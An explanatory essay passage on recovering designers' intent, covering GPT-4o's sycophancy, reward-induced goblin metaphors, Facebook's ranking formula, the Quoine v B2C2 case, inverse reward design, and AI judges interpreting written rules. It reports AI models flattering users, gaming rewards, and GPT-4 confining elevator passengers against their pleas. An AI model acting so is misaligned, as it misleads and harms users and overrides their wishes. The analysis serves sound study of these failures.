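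OpenAI published a long explanation that week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

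OpenAI can show that it hadn't wanted its model to flatter users, because the April 11, 2025 version of its *Model Spec* contains a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. OpenAI marks a reply that only praises the poem as a violation because it doesn't mention that the poem ignores the traditional 5-7-5 pattern.

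Even a record from April 11 may not be clean, because the trouble had probably begun by then. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received many puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. He later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made it too sycophantic. But OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision of the document on February 12, and that version already contained the rule.

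The rule is evidence of what OpenAI wanted but poor evidence of what it expected, since OpenAI warned in the same document that its models did "not yet fully reflect" it. The rule also covers only part of what went wrong. OpenAI listed fueling anger and urging impulsive actions among the update's faults, but none of the examples under the rule involves either. OpenAI surely opposed both, but that is an inference from the rule's purpose.

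The launch decision is harder to reconstruct. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested they liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and a week later wrote that, looking back, the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important".

That remark could easily reflect hindsight bias. Like the sentence about British caution in Fischhoff's Gurkha experiment, a tester's vague unease could gain importance once people knew the outcome. To find out whether the unease was a useful warning, OpenAI would have to count how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it hasn't published such a count.

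The testers may also have been more specific than OpenAI suggests. The company wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, in a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. They place this before the launch but don't say when the channel was created.

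Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but didn't put it in their test results. The employees also spoke to the reporters after the failure, with the benefit of hindsight. The channel's creation date and first messages would settle the matter, but only OpenAI can look them up.

Four employees told the reporters that people in the trial were more likely to come back to the new version every day, and that this had become an important measure of success by April 2025. OpenAI's account of the update leaves this out. It lists usage patterns among the things its trials measure, but explains the launch only by saying that users had responded well. If the people who approved the launch wanted more daily use, the flattering model served one of their purposes while breaking a written rule. The Model Spec does not show how they weighed that purpose against the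 rule.

OpenAI's explanation of GPT‑4o's sycophancy changed within days. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account later that week said only that several changes "may have played a part". The programmer Simon Willison had called the shorter account "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared the longer one to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries were describing a single cause, the excessive weight OpenAI had given to exchanges users liked. Further investigation may have justified the change, but people also tend to simplify explanations when they retell them. OpenAI could test the single-cause explanation by repeating the training without the new user-feedback signal.

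OpenAI also admitted that although people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "this wasn't a primary focus" at the time. If so, the designers may have had no settled intention about how a more agreeable model should treat someone in distress, beyond general rules against flattery and lying.

But other people at OpenAI had thought about this years earlier. In 2020, employees argued in memos and on Slack about Replika, an app built on OpenAI's technology, because many of its users were falling in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, tested how the technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found some of its answers disturbing. She told the *Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this in hindsight, but the memos date from 2020, so they could show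 that the company had received a warning, though not that the people who chose the reward signals in 2025 had read it.

### Goblins in the metaphors

A later surprise was much less serious. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched. The company wasn't especially alarmed until GPT-5.4, when the mentions increased again.

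OpenAI then noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. This setting accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response in other settings:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company thinks the pattern spread partly because it reused the model's outputs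 as training examples. It found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

The audit is good evidence of what caused the habit, but not of what the designers intended, because the reward would have favored goblins whether or not anybody wanted them. The evidence of intent is the surviving Nerdy prompt and the known purpose of the reward. The prompt included instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI published it with two cuts, and the published text doesn't mention creatures.

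In the Nerdy setting, an occasional goblin was the sort of thing the designers had asked for, and OpenAI concedes that a single one could be "harmless, even charming". The designers probably had no view about how many would be too many. Their intention about where the style belonged is clearer, because they had restricted the reward to the Nerdy prompt and so presumably didn't mean to change the metaphors in other settings.

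OpenAI also wrote that it had rewarded the creatures "unknowingly". The audit doesn't test this claim because it examined scores, not what people knew. The claim is easy to believe, since OpenAI had nothing to gain by secretly making its chatbot talk about goblins, but outsiders who accept it are relying on the company's word and common sense.

### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would rank the posts in people's feeds to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially with friends and family. He predicted that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would fall, but that people would find the time more valuable. His announcement is an unusually useful record because he stated both the purpose of the change and its expected effects before he knew the results.

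Facebook's ranking formula was another record, but the public learned the details only after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed thousands of internal documents. *The Wall Street Journal* used them to report in 2021 that the formula had given one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Facebook also adjusted the points based on how the people involved were connected.

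These weights partly fit the stated aim, since a long comment takes more effort than a like. But the formula scored a furious argument as highly as a friendly conversation. Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism to get more comments and reshares.

The formula may have been the mistake, like the reward for the height of the red Lego block, rather than a sign that Facebook wanted arguments. But other documents suggest a second purpose. The *Journal* reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, which worried the company. Facebook may sincerely have wanted both closer relationships and more activity. Zuckerberg's prediction is some evidence that the public aim wasn't just a cover, but he could have expected people to watch fewer videos and still hoped that they would comment more.

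*The Washington Post* found a written warning among the same documents. In 2017, Facebook had started counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. An employee wrote that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." The company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The exchange shows that two people had considered the danger, but not how seriously they took it or whether the people who approved the formula knew.

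Later documents are less useful for recovering the original intent. According to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend one proposed fix if it would substantially reduce meaningful social interactions, as Facebook measured them. This suggests he cared about the metric itself by then. He may have cared about it from the beginning, or come to treat it as the goal after managing the company by it for two years.

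### A programmer in court

The most thorough public inquiry into a programmer's intentions came from a lawsuit over cryptocurrency trades. B2C2, an English company, traded with software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. On April 19, 2017, the software sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each on an exchange run by Quoine, a Singapore company. That was roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

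The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) explains how the trades came about. Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that placed its own orders, and the offers on its exchange gradually ran out. The exchange then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. B2C2's software normally based its prices on other traders' orders. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin to keep it running when there were too few orders, and this became the best price on offer.

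Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court examined what Boonen had known between writing the program and the trades. It asked whether he had set the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and intending to take advantage of that.

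The trial court, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), had the history of the code. The fallback price started close to infinity and later came down to about 50 bitcoin, and Boonen lowered it to 10 in June 2016. Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, took the last change as evidence that Boonen wanted such trades to go through, since the exchange was more likely to reject a higher price. Boonen replied that he had been using one number for every currency pair and had replaced it with a separate price for each. He thought 50 was too high to be a safeguard, but agreed that he also wanted to keep the exchange from rejecting his orders. The history showed what he changed and when, but it was consistent with both explanations.

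B2C2 had altered its software on April 13, the day Quoine's program stopped working, and Kapoor suggested that the change might have made it place orders more often. B2C2's expert analyzed the trading data and found that the rate of orders hadn't changed, and the judge accepted his analysis.

The judge found that Boonen had known the exchange might run out of orders and that his fallback price would then apply. Boonen had thought a sale at that price unlikely, and hadn't considered in any detail how one might happen. He admitted choosing a price that B2C2 "would not regret", which the judge called opportunistic but not sinister. So Boonen intended B2C2 to do well if it sold ether for 10 bitcoin, but he apparently hadn't formed any intention about what should happen if the exchange broke down and forced its customers to buy.

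At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". When he testified 19 months later, he recalled that he had considered an error, found no sign of one in either company's system, and concluded that something incredible must have happened in the market. The email is better evidence of what he thought that morning because he wrote it before any lawsuit.

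The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contracts. The majority gave the email little weight because Boonen had sent it after the trades, much as American courts discount what lawmakers say about a law after passing it. If anything, the majority thought the email helped him, because he wouldn't have reacted that way if he had planned to exploit such a breakdown.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority's test was practically impossible to meet. Quoine would have had to prove that Boonen foresaw this particular error, or that he believed only an error could ever lead to a sale at his price. Mance would have asked instead what Boonen would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. The email shows that Boonen recognized a serious error as soon as he saw the trades. The majority rejected this sort of question as "wholly artificial",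 since both sides had chosen to let their programs trade without giving anyone a chance to check the trades first.

Mance accepted that Boonen hadn't known about the mistake when the trades took place. He and the majority disagreed about whether the law should consider only what Boonen had known, or also what he would have thought. Mance's hypothetical question requires less speculation than most, because Boonen did face the case a few hours later and described his reaction in an email. But the email shows only that he would have recognized an error, not that he would have told his software to refuse the trade, and he spent almost three years in court trying to keep the profit.

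Quoine's own software also did something its designers hadn't planned for. It took more than 3,000 bitcoin from a customer who had about 13.5, because nobody had programmed it to check whether the customer had enough. When B2C2's lawyer asked Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, whether the system had matched the orders "as designed", Lozada asked whether he meant "as intended". He first called the transfer a bug, then said it was not necessarily one, and finally called it an oversight in the design. His hesitation is understandable, since the software had followed a design that left out the check. His claim that the transfer shouldn't have happened is still credible, because hardly anyone would design an exchange to sell bitcoin that a customer doesn't have.

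The court's approach would be harder to apply to a trained model. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), and the judges could trace the price of 10 bitcoin to a number that Boonen had typed. No one at OpenAI wrote an instruction to praise a soggy cereal cafe, so even if we knew exactly what the designers were thinking when they added the user ratings, we would still have to work out how that reward led to the flattery.

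### The accounts that become public

In all four cases, the designers left some evidence of their general aim, but nobody has produced an earlier document that specified how the system should behave in the situation that caused the trouble. Investigators were also more successful at finding causes than intentions. OpenAI could measure how a reward treated the word "goblin", and Quoine could trace the trades to a change of passwords, but no similar test could establish what Boonen had hoped for when he chose the number 10.

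The cases also became public for different reasons. OpenAI chose to publish both of its accounts, but it could hardly have kept quiet about a fault that so many users had noticed. Telling the goblin story did the company little harm, and the story ends with praise for the new auditing tools that came out of the investigation. Facebook's documents became public because an employee disclosed them, and Boonen explained his code because he was suing over a large sum.

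Companies have much less reason to explain a failure if nobody outside has noticed it, or if their records show that the designers knowingly accepted the risk. The accounts they choose to publish therefore probably make designers seem more surprised and better-intentioned than they usually are. Leaks and lawsuits have the opposite bias, because employees tend to leak damaging documents and people rarely sue over harmless mistakes. We can't determine from four cases selected in these ways how often designers report their intentions accurately.

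These cases suggest that it matters who asks the questions. Boonen had to answer a hostile lawyer and an expert who had examined his code. OpenAI chose what to discuss in its account of the flattery, and the public heard about the Slack channel and the users who kept coming back only when reporters interviewed its employees. The goblin account could have similar omissions, but outsiders have had little reason to look for them. To get a fairer sample, an investigator would need access to a company's failures before the company decided which ones to explain.

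## Can intent be calculated from a reward function and its training setting?

An investigator who has a company's code can read the reward function even if nobody there will explain it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to use the function to calculate what its designer probably wanted. The method treats the written reward as evidence of the designer's aim and interprets it in light of the situations the designer wrote it for.

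In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot comes across lava, which Alice didn't penalize because she never thought of it. A robot that follows her reward function literally may drive into the lava.

A world model describes where the robot can go and what each action does, but not which results are good. A trajectory is a complete route through that world. A feature is something measurable about a trajectory, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. A reward function scores a trajectory by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The proxy reward is the function Alice writes. The true reward is the function that would score every trajectory as she values it, including trajectories she has never imagined.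 The method assumes that Alice has a true reward for lava, but if H. L. A. Hart was right about unforeseen cases, she may not.

### From the proxy to the true reward

The calculation starts by asking what Alice would probably write if we already knew what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she tends to choose proxies that make the robot behave well, by her own true standard, in the training setting:

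P(proxy | true reward, training setting) = exp(β × V) / Z

V is the true value of the behavior that the proxy produces in training. The term exp means e (about 2.72) raised to the power in parentheses. β describes how good Alice is at writing reward functions. If β is zero, she picks one at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably she picks the best one. Z, the normalizing term, is the sum of exp(β × V) over every proxy she could have written. Dividing by Z makes their probabilities add up to 1.

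Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then reverses the question:

P(true reward | proxy, training setting) ∝ P(proxy | true reward, training setting) × P(true reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the prior, is how likely each true reward seemed before anyone looked at the proxy. The result, called the posterior, gives a probability for each true reward Alice might have had in mind.

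Suppose Alice's training map has two routes to the target. The shortcut takes four steps and crosses three squares of grass, while the detour takes six steps on dirt. Each step subtracts one point. She can choose a proxy that sends the robot along the shortcut or one that sends it along the detour, and she picks the second. With β set to 1, three possible true rewards compare as follows.

| What Alice might truly want | Value of detour | Value of shortcut | Chance that she picks the detour proxy |
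|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 1 point a square, lava costs 10 | −6 | −7 | 73% |
| Grass costs 1 point a square, lava costs nothing | −6 | −7 | 73% |
| Grass costs nothing, lava costs 10 points a square | −6 | −4 | 12% |

The first two candidates differ only about lava. Neither route contains any, so Alice's choice is equally likely under both. Someone who was 90 percent sure beforehand that Alice would mind lava should therefore still be 90 percent sure. The first and third candidates differ about grass. If they seemed equally likely before Alice chose, the first now has a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86 percent.

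The method can therefore show where a specification gives no evidence of intent, even if the code contains a number there. The robot would have taken the same route in training whatever weight Alice wrote for lava, so the weight doesn't affect the result. This is sensible if the number was an accident. But the calculation would also discard a large penalty that Alice had added as a precaution, and a dated comment next to the number would then be much better evidence of her intent.

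An investigator has to choose β, so the resulting probability partly reflects her opinion of the designer. It would be 99.7 percent instead of 86 percent with β at 3, and would stay at 50 percent with β at 0.

Z is harder to compute. The detour is worth −6 to Alice whether or not she minds grass, so all the evidence about grass comes from Z, where the detour is compared with what she could have had instead. Z has only two terms in this example, but a real designer could write infinitely many proxies, and working out what the robot would do under each one is a planning problem in itself. Z also has a different value for each candidate true reward.

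Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies instead of all of them. The other treats the robot's training behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations.

### Lavaland

The researchers tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. They compared how often a robot using the method and a robot that took the proxy literally entered lava.

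In two easier versions, the robot received labels for the terrain. In one, lava had a label that never appeared in training. The other imitated specification gaming. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a racing game in which scoring points and winning go together when the designer chooses the reward, but later do not.

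Two harder versions had no label for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, which varied with the terrain. The designer's proxy used those numbers directly in one version and, in the other, used a program that classified every square as dirt, grass or target.

The robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava better than the literal robot in the easier versions and when the proxy used the 50 numbers directly. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

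The method hadn't discovered that Alice dislikes lava, because the training map gave no evidence about that. The robot avoided lava because the researchers also made it plan cautiously. It sampled reward functions that were likely to be the true one and judged each step by the lowest value any of them gave it. If it had planned with the average of the sample, it would have ignored its uncertainty. The researchers concede that a cautious robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. An investigator isn't choosing a robot's actions, so she doesn't need this caution and can simply report that the reward function is no evidence about lava.

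The experiment can't show how accurately the method recovers a person's intentions, because Alice was simulated. In the easier versions, the researchers picked her proxy at random.

### How people write reward functions

Whether the formula works for real designers depends on how they choose their rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92 percent of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They also watched 30 people with experience in the field, mostly graduate students, design a reward function for a small game. The agent in the game should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners of a grid. Participants assigned points to the four combinations of hungry or not and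 thirsty or not.

Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 encouraged the right behavior when the food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues think this supports inverse reward design, because a function that works in only some layouts is better treated as evidence of what its designer wanted than as a definition of it.

The other findings are less encouraging for the method. Most participants (83 percent) set the points by ranking how good each state was, without considering how points add up over time. One of them gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward the agent does best by drinking at the water forever, because it keeps collecting 0.3 points and never risks getting thirsty on the way to the food.

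An investigator who applied the formula to this function with a high β would conclude that the participant probably wanted the agent to drink forever. The formula allows for mistakes, but only as random slips that become rarer as they get more serious. This mistake came from a habit that most participants shared, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't modeled systematic errors. An investigator who knew about the habit could instead read the points as a ranking of states, and she would get close to what the participant said aloud while assigning the points.

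The learning algorithm matters as well. Booth and colleagues found a reward function that worked well when each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 20 percent, but badly when it reduced it by 1 percent. A designer who had tested the function only with the first setting could have been satisfied with it. Someone who later tried to infer her intent by assuming the second setting would be relying on behavior she had never seen.

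Inverse reward design works better with another habit, adjusting the points to guide the agent's learning. Nearly all the participants (97 percent) did this, for instance by rewarding the agent for quenching its thirst, although it could have learned without this help. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 people tuning rewards for a lunar landing game also chose to give frequent rewards along the way. Someone reading the thirst reward might think the designer valued drinking for its own sake. Inverse reward design is based on the behavior the points produce, so it doesn't automatically lead to this mistake.

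### What else could the designer have written?

Z has a term for each proxy the designer could have written, so an investigator has to know what her options were. If Alice's software had offered only the proxy that produces the detour, Z would have a single term. She would have chosen that proxy whatever she wanted, so the 86 percent would fall back to 50 percent.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. They imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because he hasn't noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that thinks he compared the two will infer that he likes flashy packaging and paying more.

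Freedman and colleagues simulated a person choosing the best route from one set while a robot assumed that he had chosen from another. They sorted the robot's errors into five classes, according to how the two sets overlapped and whether the best route was available to the person. The error often did no harm, and the median loss was zero in every class. But the average loss was 0.23 in the second-worst class and 2.06 in the worst. There, the best route wasn't available to the person, and some of his options were missing from the robot's set. He might choose the less bad of two bad routes, and if it was also the worst route in the robot's set, the robot would infer the opposite of what he wanted.

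They tested routes rather than reward functions, but the same problem affects the CoastRunners boat. If the designers could realistically only use a game's score or leave the game out, their use of the score is weak evidence of whether they preferred points to finishing. An investigator who assumes the designers could just as easily have rewarded finishing will infer that they preferred points.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst class of error less likely. That advice could still mislead in the boat's case, because it means assuming the designers rejected an alternative they may never have considered.

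### Asking the designer for more

A single reward function is limited evidence of intent. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combined the rewards using a version of the same formula. This took 51.4 percent less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and the resulting robots lost 69.8 percent less value in new environments.

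These designers were real people, but in the first study, the researchers showed the 30 participants the behavior they were supposed to encourage, so that there would be a right answer to check against. The study therefore tests how well people can express an aim they were given, rather than how well the formula recovers an aim of their own.

A team that revises its reward function whenever it finds a problem produces similar evidence if it keeps the old versions and the cases that prompted each change. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats each revision as a new observation of what the designer wants. Its program also searches for driving situations where the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer. In tests with simulated designers and robotics experts, the program found harder cases and sped up design.

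*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the designer choose between reward functions. In its example, Alice wants a program to buy her plane tickets, and she adjusts its reward until it picks the flight she likes best, a nonstop one for $7. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one. Her final reward shows which flight she considers best but not how she would rank the others. The method offers her two rewards, one that would make the program buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

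In simulations, small questions like this gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, but the simulated people answered exactly as the formula assumes. Mindermann and colleagues also admit that their method can't infer the value of a feature absent from the training environment, so it wouldn't help with lava.

The timing of the designer's answer matters. If someone offers Alice the same choice after the program has bought her an overnight ticket, her answer will show what she prefers now. The formula provides no way to tell whether she intended this all along or has since changed her mind.

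### Prompts and language models

Designers also specify behavior in words, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) argues that a prompt, like a reward function, is a proxy for intent. The user's intent includes requirements she never stated and alternatives she rejected without recording them.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to language with a simulation about picking mushrooms. A speaker thinking only about the patch in front of her tends to name a mushroom to pick, while one thinking about many future patches tends to describe what makes a mushroom good, such as its color. The listener infers from the remark what the speaker values.

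This worked best when the listener knew how far ahead the speaker was thinking. When the speaker had considered only one patch but the listener assumed she was planning for many, the listener overgeneralized and did worse than a listener who took her words literally. Treating the speaker's foresight as unknown reduced this risk. The speakers were simulated, but people who interpret a prompt after a failure could easily make the same mistake, because hindsight may lead them to treat a remark about one case as a general policy.

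More recent methods use language models to help fill gaps in the evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) teach a robot arm to carry a cup by having people guide the arm. If a person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, the demonstrations don't show whether she was indifferent to the laptop or concentrating on the cup. As with lava, any preference about the laptop fits the evidence equally well. In simulations, Merker and colleagues had GPT-5.2 decide which features a typical person would care about. Their program then looked for those that varied suspiciously across the demonstrations and requested new demonstrations that addressed them.

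They also tested such requests with 12 people. The robot learned better rewards when its requests named the uncertain feature than when they only asked for more demonstrations. But part of the advantage came from how the researchers weighted the new demonstrations. When they used the same weighting for every kind of request, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

A language model's judgment of what people usually care about is a reasonable prior for a robot that has to act. Using that judgment to reconstruct intent is riskier, because the model can fill every gap with a sensible aim that the designer never had. *GIFT Test Time Reward Generalization from Human Intent* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu) keeps the model's guess closer to the evidence by having it compare behavior a person preferred with behavior that person didn't prefer.

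Language models can also write the reward functions, which removes the human choice that the formula starts from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model proposes a reward, trains a robot with it, checks the result and tries again. In one simulation, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. If a model wrote the reward and it was selected by its benchmark score, the code is mainly evidence of what the benchmark measured, and the task description would be better evidence of what the person wanted.

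Other methods work backward from a trained model's behavior. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) infers reward functions from language models trained to be less toxic, and *The Alignment Auditor* adds a way to identify prompts for which such an inference can't be trusted. These methods are meant to show what a model has learned to pursue, which may not be what its designers wanted. The agent that followed the anti-expert bot, for example, had a correct reward but learned the wrong goal from it. Comparing the goal inferred from behavior with the one inferred from the written reward might help locate such faults.

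### Which setting counts?

Inverse reward design resembles reading a law in the context of its enactment, since in both the investigator asks what situation the drafters faced when they chose their text. A lawyer can apply the answer to a new case more freely. She could argue that Alice would obviously object to lava, because a robot that melts can't reach its target. The calculation will reflect that argument only if somebody has built it into the prior. But the calculation's assumptions are explicit, so two investigators who get different results can find out whether they disagree about the prior, the designer's skill and options, or the training setting.

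Calculating intent also requires a far more exact record than a lawyer needs. An investigator has to know which environments the designers had in mind, which rewards they could have chosen and which learning algorithm they expected to use.

The boat example shows how much the result can depend on the training setting. If an investigator enters the course with the lagoon, she will infer that the designers probably wanted the boat to circle, because the method rests on the assumption that they chose a reward whose results they would approve of in that setting. If she enters the ordinary races they presumably pictured, she can't use the method to determine whether they wanted the boat to score points or finish the race.

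Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the setting as the one the designer believes the agent will face, so the second version is the right one to use. But OpenAI's code and training logs would show only the course the boat raced on. To find out what the designers had pictured, an investigator would need notes from before the training run or would have to ask people who have since watched the boat circle.

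## Do AI models read written rules as the authors meant them?

Inverse reward design interprets a formula, but companies also instruct chatbots in ordinary language and use other AI models to judge whether a chatbot has followed the instructions. The judge's reading of the instructions then replaces the authors'. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises draft answers using a written principle. A model then picks which of two answers fits a principle better, and those choices help train the final chatbot. If the judge takes "harm" to mean only physical harm, the chatbot will tend to learn that meaning. An investigator who later uses the same judge to check the chatbot against the rule may not detect the misreading.

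### Five judges and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examined how far such judges agree. It adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and drew 5,000 real conversations from a public collection. Five openly available models judged whether the AI's answer in a conversation complied with a single rule. The study tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations, then used all 5,000 for the five rules that caused the most disagreement.

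They measured disagreement by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of judges who give a particular verdict, and Σ means summing over all the verdicts. If all five judges agree, the entropy is zero. If they split four to one, it is about 0.72, and if they split three to two, it is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), or about 0.97. The result is the same whichever verdict has the majority, so entropy can't show whether the three judges or the two have read the rule correctly.

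For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed in 86 percent of conversations about a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and in 94 percent about a rule that answers must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. The equality rule's average entropy was 0.81, which implies that the judges split three to two in about half of all conversations. They disagreed in only 24 percent of conversations about a rule on opposing torture and slavery.

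Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers adapted the rules. Anthropic wrote the originals for comparing two answers, for instance by asking which one most supports freedom and equality. He and colleagues turned them into requirements for a single answer. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and the answer doesn't mention equality, it is unclear whether the answer has failed to "clearly recognize" a right to equality. Anthropic didn't have to decide this, because it only asked which of two answers was better. The high figures are therefore weak evidence that the judges misread what Anthropic meant.

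The researchers also tested how the judges read rules by default. They gave each judge a narrow instruction to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words (roughly textualism) and a broad one to serve the rule's purpose (roughly purposivism). When the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the judge's verdict without any instruction more often matched the one it gave under the broad instruction. This was true of all five judges on average, although most of them read a few rules narrowly, including one against offending non-Western cultural traditions. The people in the experiments on letter and purpose had leaned toward the letter. Models may therefore read some rules less literally than the people who write them, though the two groups judged different rules.

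Reading a rule broadly can lead a model to harm people. In a separate demonstration, the researchers put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator during a deadly epidemic. They gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 locked two passengers in to protect them, and still refused to release them after 16 hours of shouting and crying.

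A broad reading does not necessarily aim at the real authors' intent either. Judges were instructed to ask what "a reasonable human designer" would have wanted. Like Hart and Sacks's reasonable legislators, this designer may have purposes that no actual author held.

### Ways to make judges agree

He and colleagues next tested whether judges agree more when their instructions name a method of interpretation. They used the narrow and broad methods and ten others based on maxims that lawyers apply to statutes. The table gives the average entropy for the five rules that had divided the judges most.

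| Rule | No method named | Most successful method | Least successful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Telling the judges which method of interpretation to use usually increased their agreement, but no method was best for every rule. The judges agreed most on the rules about equality and human control when they had to assume that the authors deliberately left out anything they didn't list, but that method helped least with the rule on assumptions about the user. An investigator can't use agreement to identify the authors' own method, because the authors may never have thought of the one that produces the most agreement.

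The researchers also had a small model rewrite five rules so that different methods would lead to the same verdict. With the best rewrites, the average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. This time a single judge applied all 12 methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether different models would agree about the new wording.

One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, but its rewrite only forbids promoting or condoning them. It is easy to agree that an answer about a spreadsheet complies with the rewrite, even though the answer does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the rewrite largely kept the original meaning, though the researchers cite it as an example of a subtle change.

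Another rewriting method turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Six of the seven people thought this significantly changed the rule's meaning, and the seventh was unsure.

### Agreement is not fidelity

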